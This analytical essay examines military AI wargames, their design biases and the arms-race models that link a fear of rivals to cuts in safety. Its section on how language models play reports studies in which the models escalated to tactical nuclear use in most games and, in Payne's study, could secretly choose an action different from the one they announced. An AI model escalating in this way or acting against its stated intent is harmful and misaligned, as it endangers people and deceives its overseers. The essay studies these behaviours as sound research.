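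- China was better placed to use drones in 2024 than either the United States or Taiwan, because it already had a large and varied fleet.

Ukraine kept inventing new ways to use drones, and Russia kept adapting and then building more drones than Ukraine could. The Belfer study reports that drones on the battlefield there became less effective from late summer 2024, as jamming and false satellite-navigation signals improved. A wargame that gives the friendly side a new drone but leaves the enemy with last year's jammer will not show this adaptation.

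Both studies favour buying more drones, and the CNAS study urges the United States to close the gap rapidly. Their reservations are about which drones would work and what else has to be in place. A result like "blue won with a swarm" tends to obscure those questions.

### Single games, poor records and interested sponsors

Large wargames are expensive, so organisers may play a given scenario and force only once. One result doesn't reveal much about the odds. A force with a one-in-three chance of winning may still win its only game, and a force with an even chance will lose three in a row one time in eight. Professional wargamers would rightly say that their games aren't meant to estimate odds and that the reasons for a defeat matter more than the tally. But those reasons usually aren't made public, while the tally reaches Congress and the newspapers.

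Secrecy makes the reasons harder to judge. Outsiders can't tell how closely the Air Force's own models resemble RAND's, according to The War Zone, or whether CNAS's televised game of 2022 included a drone swarm. Even people with access may struggle to judge them. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, describes the Pentagon's central archive of wargames as full of half-documented exercises, and says the Pentagon's own leaders admit to unsound adjudication and too little research. ARI wants Congress to fund a new wargaming centre, so it has a reason to make the problems look serious, but its complaint about records is specific enough for officials to check.

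The Mitchell Institute's comparison of two future Air Forces, published in April 2026, shows how a sponsor's interests can shape what people conclude from a result. The institute's parent association promotes American air power. In the game, set in 2035, "Team Doolittle" played the currently planned force, and "Team Mitchell" played one with more bombers and drones, as well as the F-47, a fighter still in development. Over three moves, the teams deployed, fought the invasion and then tried to sustain a long war. The organisers judged that Team Doolittle's approach would fail because China could keep bringing up reinforcements, while Team Mitchell, which could also strike deep inside China, might have stopped the invasion.

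According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the players unanimously preferred Team Mitchell's force. This was to be expected, because players who don't have to pay for a force will usually choose the better-equipped one. The teams also differed in several aircraft, so the comparison can't isolate what the drones contributed. The final report recommended shifting money to the Air Force and the Navy, mainly from the Army, and an Army-funded institute might have designed a different game.

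Some findings hold despite these objections. Both teams would have lost more aircraft to missiles hitting their bases than to combat in the air, and neither could have sustained a long war. Team Mitchell ran short of aircraft even though it had the force its organisers favoured, with the capabilities they chose to give it. The institute has continued its wargaming, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict* (2026) describes a three-day game in June 2026 meant to stress notional forces of 2036.

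### What wargames do well

Wargames are much better at exposing a bad plan than at showing that a new weapon will work. If the designers give the weapon generous performance figures and the blue team still loses, the plan probably has a serious flaw, because real equipment rarely does better than its advocates assume. A win under the same figures is only weak evidence for the weapon. The joint game of October 2020 revealed how badly the blue team depended on its networks, which caused some embarrassment but no loss of life.

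The US Navy's games between the world wars are the classic example of successful wargaming. Officers repeatedly played out a Pacific war against Japan, varying the rules, scenarios and players. They learned that aircraft carriers could fight independently instead of staying with the battleships as scouts and support. The games also helped the Navy drop an unworkable plan to rush straight across the Pacific. In June 1942 three American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet at Midway and sank four carriers, losing one of their own. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said the games had anticipated nearly every aspect of the war, as ARI recounts.

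People do tend to remember the games that came true, but the Navy also had two advantages that most games about military AI lack. It ran wargames for about twenty years, so no single result mattered much. It also had real carriers, so it could try ideas from the games in the fleet exercises of the 1920s and 1930s and see whether pilots could carry them out. A programme that goes straight from a winning game to a purchase skips such trials and misses the facts they would supply.

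### How to get better evidence from a game

ARI mostly proposes institutional reforms. It wants a joint centre under the secretary's office to train and certify wargamers, put past games into a searchable digital archive, and develop measures of a game's usefulness. These reforms would make it easier to compare the assumptions of different games but wouldn't correct them, so organisers also need to change how games are played.

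The simplest change is to publish the performance figures assumed for any system that doesn't exist yet, or at least give them to the officials who will use the result. Organisers could then repeat the decisive part of the game with different figures. Suppose blue wins when the drones recognise 90% of ships, wins narrowly at 75% and loses at 60%. The useful finding is that the drones need to recognise roughly three ships in four. Testers can measure the real software's recognition rate, and if it is 55% in rough weather, it will be clear that the victory doesn't apply.

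Organisers can also make the new system fail during play. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which they did so, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a 2026 confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between many small Chinese militia boats and an American aircraft carrier with its escorts. In the first move, each team set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well trained its crew was. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats, whatever the team had recommended.

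Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the experts did, though with only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that a warning about reliability in a briefing paper will make commanders more careful. Players who have to deal with an accident may learn something that the warning didn't teach them.

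### The Pentagon's plans for AI players

Repeating a wargame is expensive when it means bringing generals back for another two weeks, and the Pentagon hopes AI can make it cheap. Its AI strategy of January 2026 launched Ender's Foundry, a project for AI-enabled simulation. The argument for speed now extends to wargaming itself. Scale AI, which sells such technology to the Pentagon, lists Ender's Foundry among the strategy's "Pace-Setting Projects" and calls for a force-wide surge of experiments, arguing that the United States risks falling behind because its institutions move too slowly.

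In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype for planning campaigns and testing battle scenarios. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine language models, simulations and wargames among AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on their own. Two months later Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

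The Air Force has the most ambitious plans. In November 2025 it asked companies for software in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a battle and play against each other, against people or alongside them. It wanted games to run faster than real time, with as many as 10,000 simulations for each decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force department's director of studies and analysis, said the department would use the same AI tools for the blue and red sides. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey 2026) reported that he also suggested AI "personas" of commanders might help represent the fog of war, the confusion that existing models handle badly.

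WarMatrix, a more cautious system that the Air Force first used in a wargame in 2026, combines existing models and data and uses AI to speed up the analysis. The US Department of Defense promises that users will be able to audit its results and see its assumptions, and that human judgement will stay central to adjudication. If the department keeps those promises, WarMatrix could fix several of the faults described above without replacing any human players.

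In the late 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered computer simulations to reduce human subjectivity in wargames. The Pentagon returned to large games with human players after he left. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research finding that early military attempts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play and also more use of nuclear weapons.

### How language models play

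The early experiments with language models used systems from 2023 and 2024. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented nations. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, though peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Such occasional actions are a particular problem for wargamers because they may not appear in a handful of games.

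Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same two-move game as their 214 experts. Each model simulated a discussion among six players and then chose from 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for nine. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, came closest to the human teams by that count, but it was also the most willing of the three to fire on Chinese vessels. It became more willing when the researchers included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. Counting matches can mislead because it gives firing on a ship the same weight as gathering more intelligence.

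The simulated discussions were worse than the decisions. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that continued even when the researchers told the models that players must debate. The researchers also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one version and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did.

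That casts doubt on the Air Force's personas, although the models involved are now at least two years old. Newer models do seem to take on a character. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and models playing that leader wrote about exploiting the reputation. No people played the same game, so it is unclear whether the models behaved as a real leader of that kind would.

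Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose one.

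GPT-5.2 lost every game without a time limit and won 75% of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in all of the games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features. The Taiwan games also involve time pressure, because their designers give blue a week to ten days before the invasion succeeds. If AI agents play those games, the time limit may affect how aggressively they play as well as which weapons arrive in time.

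Three of the 21 games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only one did so by deliberate choice. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which the simulation escalated to all-out war under a rule that occasionally replaces a move with a more violent one. The rule is a good idea because real crises involve accidents, but a reader told only that "GPT-5.2 started two nuclear wars" would blame the model for escalation that the rule caused.

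A much larger experiment had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and asked each resulting question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

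Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a rate per decision and the second a rate per game. Payne's games had two players and averaged about 16 turns, so the models had around 31 chances per game to use a nuclear weapon. At 2% per decision, at least one use would occur in about 47% of games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models and from the design, since Payne's players had to respond to a threatening opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from a list. Neither figure predicts what a model would do in a real headquarters, but someone commissioning a wargame could choose the design that favors a frightening or a reassuring result.

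Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often disagreed with themselves. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The country mattered too. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers are careful not to call it bias. (Scale AI, which built Thunderforge, co-wrote this study, so the company has helped to document a weakness in the kind of product it sells.)

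The language used in a wargame can also change what a model does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a simplified game in which a nuclear strike guarantees victory and the other side can't retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language.

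Touchent didn't test Chinese, but an organiser who wants an AI red team to think like Chinese commanders will have to choose a language for it to reason in, and that choice might matter more than anything in the persona. An organiser who doesn't know about these experiments would probably default to English.

### What ten thousand games would add

Repeating a game many times does reduce the uncertainty due to chance. In the drone example, where each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, 100 simulated attacks would put the success rate at 66%, give or take about nine percentage points. With 10,000 attacks, the margin shrinks to about one point. Analysts could also find rare disasters that a single game would almost certainly miss, such as a player escalating only once in a hundred games.

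The extra runs do not correct a wrong input. If the software recognises only half of the ships, the true success rate is about 36%, but the simulation will still give 66%, with a narrow margin of error. Using the same language model for every player makes this worse, because the model's tendencies affect all 10,000 games in the same way, whereas a thousand human officers would make different mistakes.

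Fast games add evidence when analysts vary the assumptions, for example by setting recognition at 50% as well as 90%, simulating a blockade as well as an invasion, using several AI models, and giving red teams better jammers. Jensen and colleagues recommend similar practices for testing AI models, including repeated runs, different countries in the main role, and clear records of how researchers wrote the scenarios. Payne, who is enthusiastic about having models play thousands of games, thinks the results will be useful only if researchers first calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning.

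Calibration is hardest for the games that matter most, because nobody has records of how Chinese and American leaders behave in a war over Taiwan. Wargames with human players can fill some of that gap. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the Lamparth study, designs games to learn how people decide when information is incomplete and their assumptions fail, as she discusses in *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026). An AI player can't replace the people in such a game, because their decisions are what it studies.

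Playing a wargame ten thousand times can show that the outcome depends on whether a drone's software recognises at least three ships in four. Finding out whether the software can do that requires test flights over real ships, in bad weather and with a jammer running.

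## Why fear of a close rival lowers investment in safety

Test flights over real ships in bad weather take months, and an official who thinks a rival is about to catch up may decide that is too long. Several researchers have modelled this decision as a race in which each competitor divides its effort between safety and speed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents the model closest to the military case. In it, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new military technology, and if the winner has been careless, the technology causes a disaster that hurts both.

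### The model

Each state i starts with a capability xᵢ, which stands for its money, skills and research base. It then chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety takes resources away from performance, one for one, so performance is

kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ

The level of safety a state chooses is also the probability that its technology works without a disaster if it wins. A state that chooses 0.2 and wins therefore has an 80% chance of causing one.

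The better performer is more likely to win, but luck matters too:

Pr(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is zero, both states are equally likely to win. If m is very large, a state with even a slight lead almost always wins.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins and no disaster occurs. At η = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The expected payoff is

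sᵢ · Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) · sⱼ · Pr(j wins)

Enmity in this sense depends on both the technology and how much the two states hate each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race for a next-generation fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because the loser would be only slightly worse off than the winner. Much of what armed forces call AI, such as software for sorting supply requests, is probably closer to the tank than to the atomic bomb in how much worse off the loser would be.

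### Two equal rivals

Suppose two states have equal capability and both know it, with m = 10 and η = 1. If both chose full safety, each would have a 50% chance of winning safely. But if only one cut its safety to 0.8, it would win 88% of the time, and its chance of winning safely would rise to 70%. The other state has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety.

Both states stop lowering safety at 0.20, where each wins half the time but only one win in five is safe, so each has a 10% chance of a safe win. If one state went down to 0.10, its chance of winning would rise to 73%, but its chance of a safe win would fall to 7%. If it went back up to 0.30, it would win only 27% of the time, and its chance of a safe win would fall to 8%. Neither state can gain by changing its safety level alone, though each would have five times the chance of a safe win if both chose full safety.

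The general result takes a little calculus. Write P for state i's chance of winning. A small increase in safety makes a win more likely to be a safe one, which is worth P. It also lowers the chance of winning, at a rate of m·P·(1 − P), and each lost chance costs the difference between a win and a loss, sᵢ − (1 − η)sⱼ. At the best choice the gain equals the cost:

P = m · P · (1 − P) · [sᵢ − (1 − η)sⱼ]

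Equal rivals choose the same safety s and each win half the time, so P = ½ and the bracket shrinks to ηs. That gives ½ = m · ¼ · ηs, or

s = 2 / (mη)

Safety can't exceed 1, so equal rivals choose full safety whenever mη is 2 or less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not give this formula. They note that when states know each other's capabilities, the solution generally has no closed form unless decisiveness is infinite. Equal rivals are an exception because symmetry makes their case easy to solve. With infinite decisiveness, they find that the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. Equal rivals have no gap, so their safety is zero, which matches the formula because 2/(mη) also falls to zero as m grows.

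| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety of equal rivals, η = 1 | Safety of equal rivals, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Nobody has measured m or η for a real arms race, and a disaster risk of 80% would be absurdly high for most military software. The direction of the effects in the model is therefore more useful than its exact numbers. Rivals cut safety more when a small lead matters more and when losing is worse.

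### When one side is ahead

Suppose one state has a capability lead of 0.3, with m = 10 and η = 1 as before, and both states know about the gap. The leader then chooses a safety level of about 0.35 and the laggard about 0.14. The leader can give up part of its lead to be safer and still win 71% of the time, while the laggard has a chance only if it cuts safety further. The overall risk of disaster is 71%, compared with 80% for equal rivals.

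Suppose instead that the leader wrongly believes the gap is zero. It then behaves like one of two equal rivals and cuts its safety from 0.35 to 0.20. This example illustrates how a mistaken belief would work and is not one of the paper's results. If the laggard knows the truth and stays at 0.14, the leader's chance of winning, already 71%, rises to 92%. But its chance of winning safely falls from 25% to 18%, and the overall risk of disaster goes back up to about 80%.

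So fear of a close rival lowers safety only in a state that is ahead or thinks it is. In this example, a state that is behind raises its safety from 0.14 to 0.20 when it catches up.

### How a wargame can change the inputs

A state acts on what its officials believe about decisiveness, enmity and the rival's capability, and a wargame can change all three beliefs. This is an interpretation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who do not discuss wargames.

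The Taiwan games cover a short war and usually end with a winner. If the result depends on whether blue's drones recognise slightly more or fewer ships, a small difference in performance seems to decide the war. Real wars often give the loser of the first round time to adapt, which would mean lower decisiveness (m).

Enmity (η) measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Players in a wargame see the lost ships and the captured island, but rarely see their own software cause a disaster, because few organisers make the new weapon fail during play, although Lamparth and colleagues did. A game that shows only the defeat makes η look higher than it is.

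Organisers have good reasons to give the red team strong forces, because players learn little from a weak opponent. CSIS's game for lawmakers in July 2026 assumed that China had AI as capable as Mythos. Someone who remembers such an assumption as a finding will make the mistake in the illustration above, believing that the rival's AI is as capable as their own side's.

The effects of these changes multiply. For an official who begins with m = 4 and η = 0.5 and thinks the rival is equal, the best choice is full safety. If a game raises only η to 1, the best level of safety falls to 0.50. If it raises only m to 10, the best level falls to 0.40, and if it does both, the best level falls to 0.20.

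A wargame can also lower the inputs. A long stalemate suggests low decisiveness, and repeated failures of the red team's own AI suggest a weaker rival. Wargames tend to raise the inputs because of which scenarios planners choose to play and which results officials repeat afterwards.

### When it helps to know the rival's position

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that better intelligence about a rival can either reduce or increase risk-taking, depending on decisiveness. It might reduce risk-taking by correcting exaggerated fear. But in *Racing to the precipice*, an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know more about each other take greater risks.

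The paper compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When public information reveals a wide gap, states compete less, because the leader feels secure and the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners. When it reveals that they are close, they cut safety sharply. In the paper's simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the effect of discovering a close race is larger when m is above about 6, so public information raises the risk. Below that, public information lowers the risk, because cutting corners gives little advantage even in a close race.

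The space race illustrates the dangerous case. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, he revived the delayed Vanguard project. An American satellite test failed that December, and another succeeded in January 1958. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates the reassuring case. Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build a bomb but were visibly far behind the nuclear powers, and they stayed out of the race.

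In a Taiwan scenario, an accurate estimate that China is far behind would probably make American development safer, but an estimate that China is level could make it less safe, particularly if officials also believe that a small lead wins the war. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest openness mainly for the early stages of a technology, when progress is uncertain and a small lead is unlikely to decide the outcome.

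Sharing the technology itself is different from revealing who is ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing AI companies and finds that if they all published their results at once, they would slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none could get ahead. Rival armed forces are very unlikely to share targeting software in this way.

### Capable laggards and safer technology

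*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds timing to the race by letting states deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or can accept losing. The danger comes from a hostile laggard nearly as capable as the leader, because it might win by taking the risk of deploying early.

In that situation the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in the worked example above it was highest when the rivals were level. The results differ because the models treat capability differently. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that has caught up can match its earlier performance with a version it now understands well, so it no longer has to gamble on its newest design. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the only effect of capability is to help a state win, and a close race tempts the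 leader to cut corners on safety. Both effects seem likely in practice, since a navy that has just caught up has more experience with its software, while its rival has a new reason to hurry.

Another finding is that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. Suppose a navy has a simple drone with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident and a more powerful one with a 20% chance. It uses only the simple drone because the other is too dangerous. If engineers cut the powerful drone's risk to 8%, the navy may find that acceptable and switch to it, which raises the risk from 2% to 8%. Cutting it to 1% would have left everyone better off. Economists call this effect risk compensation, and it occurs when states have been holding back their riskiest systems. Where states already use those systems, any safety improvement helps, so the finding is a poor reason to skip safety research on weapons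 in service.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they fall behind. In it, 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for a prize. In every round, a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

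The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, they found that an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80% to 90% for a player who was level and had just played safe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who were further behind played unsafe more often, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

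These patterns were found in a search after the main predictions failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a military accident could hurt both sides. Still, the finding that players copy an unsafe opponent is plausible, and it suggests that a rumour about a rival's carelessness could do as much damage as one about its progress.

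### Three estimates that proved wrong

If fear of a rival lowers safety, we would expect states that overestimated a rival to have taken risks they later regretted. Three cases from the nuclear age allow a rough test.

#### The German bomb

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that the danger was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to promote the American one if he had known this.

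Decisiveness also seems to have risen, as the model requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could predict fairly well how long the work would take, and secrecy and spending grew.

Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the Manhattan Project started in a hurry, but not why the hurry continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the Trinity test. If that fear had been the main reason for accepting the risk, the project should have had time to slow down, but it didn't. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a programme of that size was hard to slow.

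#### The missile gap, 1957–61

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Better intelligence in 1961 showed that it had four, at a time when the United States had 40.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev hoped the Americans would think they were far behind and give up. But he boasted without offering proof, and the Americans, who believed they were behind, rushed to build more. Publicly demonstrating a real lead might have discouraged them, but he didn't have one.

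The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the gap was imaginary, which weakens the hope that better intelligence will restore caution. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 of these missiles, and most of the build-up came after the discovery. By then the programme had factories and contracts, and a frightened Soviet Union was likely to respond. The case is good evidence that a false estimate can start a rush, but weak evidence about safety, because missile counts don't show how carefully either side tested its weapons.

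#### VRYAN

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political measures into a single score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

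The score may have been roughly right, since the Soviet economy really was falling behind. The mistake was to treat weakness as a sign that the United States might attack, which it was not planning to do. A wargame that begins with an invasion encourages a similar mistake. The precise number probably made matters worse, because 45 looks like a measurement even when analysts chose the 40,000 weights by judgement.

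VRYAN is the weakest test of the race model among the three cases, because Soviet leaders used it to watch for an attack, not to decide how much to test a new weapon. But it does show that a government took a computed comparison seriously enough to worry about its survival, a worry that would count as high enmity in the race model.

These cases are also a biased sample. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate the model, and false alarms are easier to remember than a government's correct estimates of a rival. A fair test would need a list of technology races, with estimates of the rival and records of safety work for each.

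### What the model leaves out

The model is hard to apply to military AI mainly because it assumes that safety always reduces performance. Much of the safety testing of a weapon also tests its performance. A drone that mistakes a ferry for a destroyer endangers civilians and wastes a missile. Finding and fixing the fault takes time, but it makes the drone both safer and more effective. The trade-off between safety and performance is strongest for work that gives the user no advantage in battle, such as preventing two opposing systems from triggering each other.

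The basic model also assumes that the race has a single winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real arms race, both sides field their systems, often in many versions over many years. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. In the worked example, equal rivals who contribute equally to the danger would invest 0.10 in safety instead of 0.20, so the basic model is too optimistic on this point.

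The model treats each state as a single, rational decision-maker, but the Pentagon set Replicator's deadline partly to fit its own budget calendar. Officials who want money and companies that want contracts may also talk about a close rival because it helps them get funded, whether or not they believe it. The model takes the information each side has as given, although governments bluff, spy and leak. Because states in the model choose only once, they can't restore safety after learning that they were wrong, though the history of the missile gap suggests that real states may not do so either.

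### If disaster is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of contest and concludes that two selfish states might both stop racing. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so the stakes are much higher than with drones. Each state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and accepts none. The important difference is that this model allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing.

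Take equal rivals again, with the same decisiveness as before (m = 10) and a race in which the loser gets nothing. Measure the cost of catastrophe, C, in units of the difference between winning and losing. Their formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
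- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on trust, so a wargame that convinces officials the other side is racing could start a race that neither side wants.

The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest, because only the relative sizes of the payoffs affect a state's choice. Making catastrophe worse than defeat therefore has the same effect as lowering enmity. In a winner-takes-all race, the harm from catastrophe, C, corresponds to an enmity of η = 1/(1 + C). At C = 1.6, enmity is about 0.38, and the formula for equal rivals gives a safety level of 0.52, well short of a pause. Roussel and colleagues get a pause because their states have only two options. If states could also make small cuts in safety, a full pause between equals would hold only if C were at least 4. An agreement to pause is therefore much easier to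 sustain if each side would notice small violations.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse catastrophe deters no one. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a state suffers the catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so only the benefit of leading affects its decision. Tan and those who think a worse catastrophe does deter states disagree mainly about whether the rival's behaviour is already fixed. Tan's argument is strong for a race in its last days, but much weaker while each side can still respond to the other.

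Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that second situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and the risk of disaster grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high enough, the leader can pause and let its rival catch up, because both then have reason to stay at a safe pace. At intermediate levels, either racing or staying at a safe pace can persist.

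Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But they find restraint harder to sustain if each side can hide its progress for a time, because a side that cheats can then build a larger lead before the other responds. Military programmes can stay secret for years, which could make restraint between the two countries harder.

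## How rival programmes drive each other, and what that does in a crisis

The race models take each side's information about the other as given, but in practice much of it comes from watching what the other side builds. If losing a Taiwan wargame leads the United States to order thousands of drones, Chinese planners have to assume they will face those drones, and may order more of their own. The designers of the next American game then have good reason to give the red team a stronger force, which makes another American defeat more likely.

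A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own defence make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, because it may deter an attack, but it becomes a problem when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither army gained much.

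### Why software makes the dilemma worse

States can ease a security dilemma by showing each other what they have. Nuclear inspectors could verify this by measuring physical objects. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished the two missiles by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can study a neural network's internals, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

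Inspectors who boarded one of the invented boats could count its missiles. They could not tell whether its software waits for an operator before firing, and an update could change the answer overnight. The boat's owner would also struggle to prove that it was being restrained. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that disclosure might reveal a system's capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on Replicator.)

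Testing is even harder to see than capability. If a navy tests its boats for a year, a satellite photograph of the harbour looks much the same as if it had done nothing. Scharre therefore suggests that states spend visibly on test facilities and safety research, and publish how they test even if they keep the results secret.

### What the evidence about China shows

The evidence about China's military AI is strongest on manufacturing. Besides building the large drone fleet that CNAS described, China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). These exports suggest that Chinese factories can make drone parts in very large numbers, but they don't show how well a Chinese drone finds targets without an operator, which is what an American planner would most like to know.

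Essays by Chinese officers are weaker evidence of what China's armed forces are buying. Scharre cites Chinese writing about a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human decisions, including a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Less than two months later Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked publicly how the United States would respond if competitors let machines make decisions faster than people can, even if the machines made bad ones. By 2017 American authors were calling a similar prospect "hyperwar", and readers in either country could mistake the other's essays for military plans.

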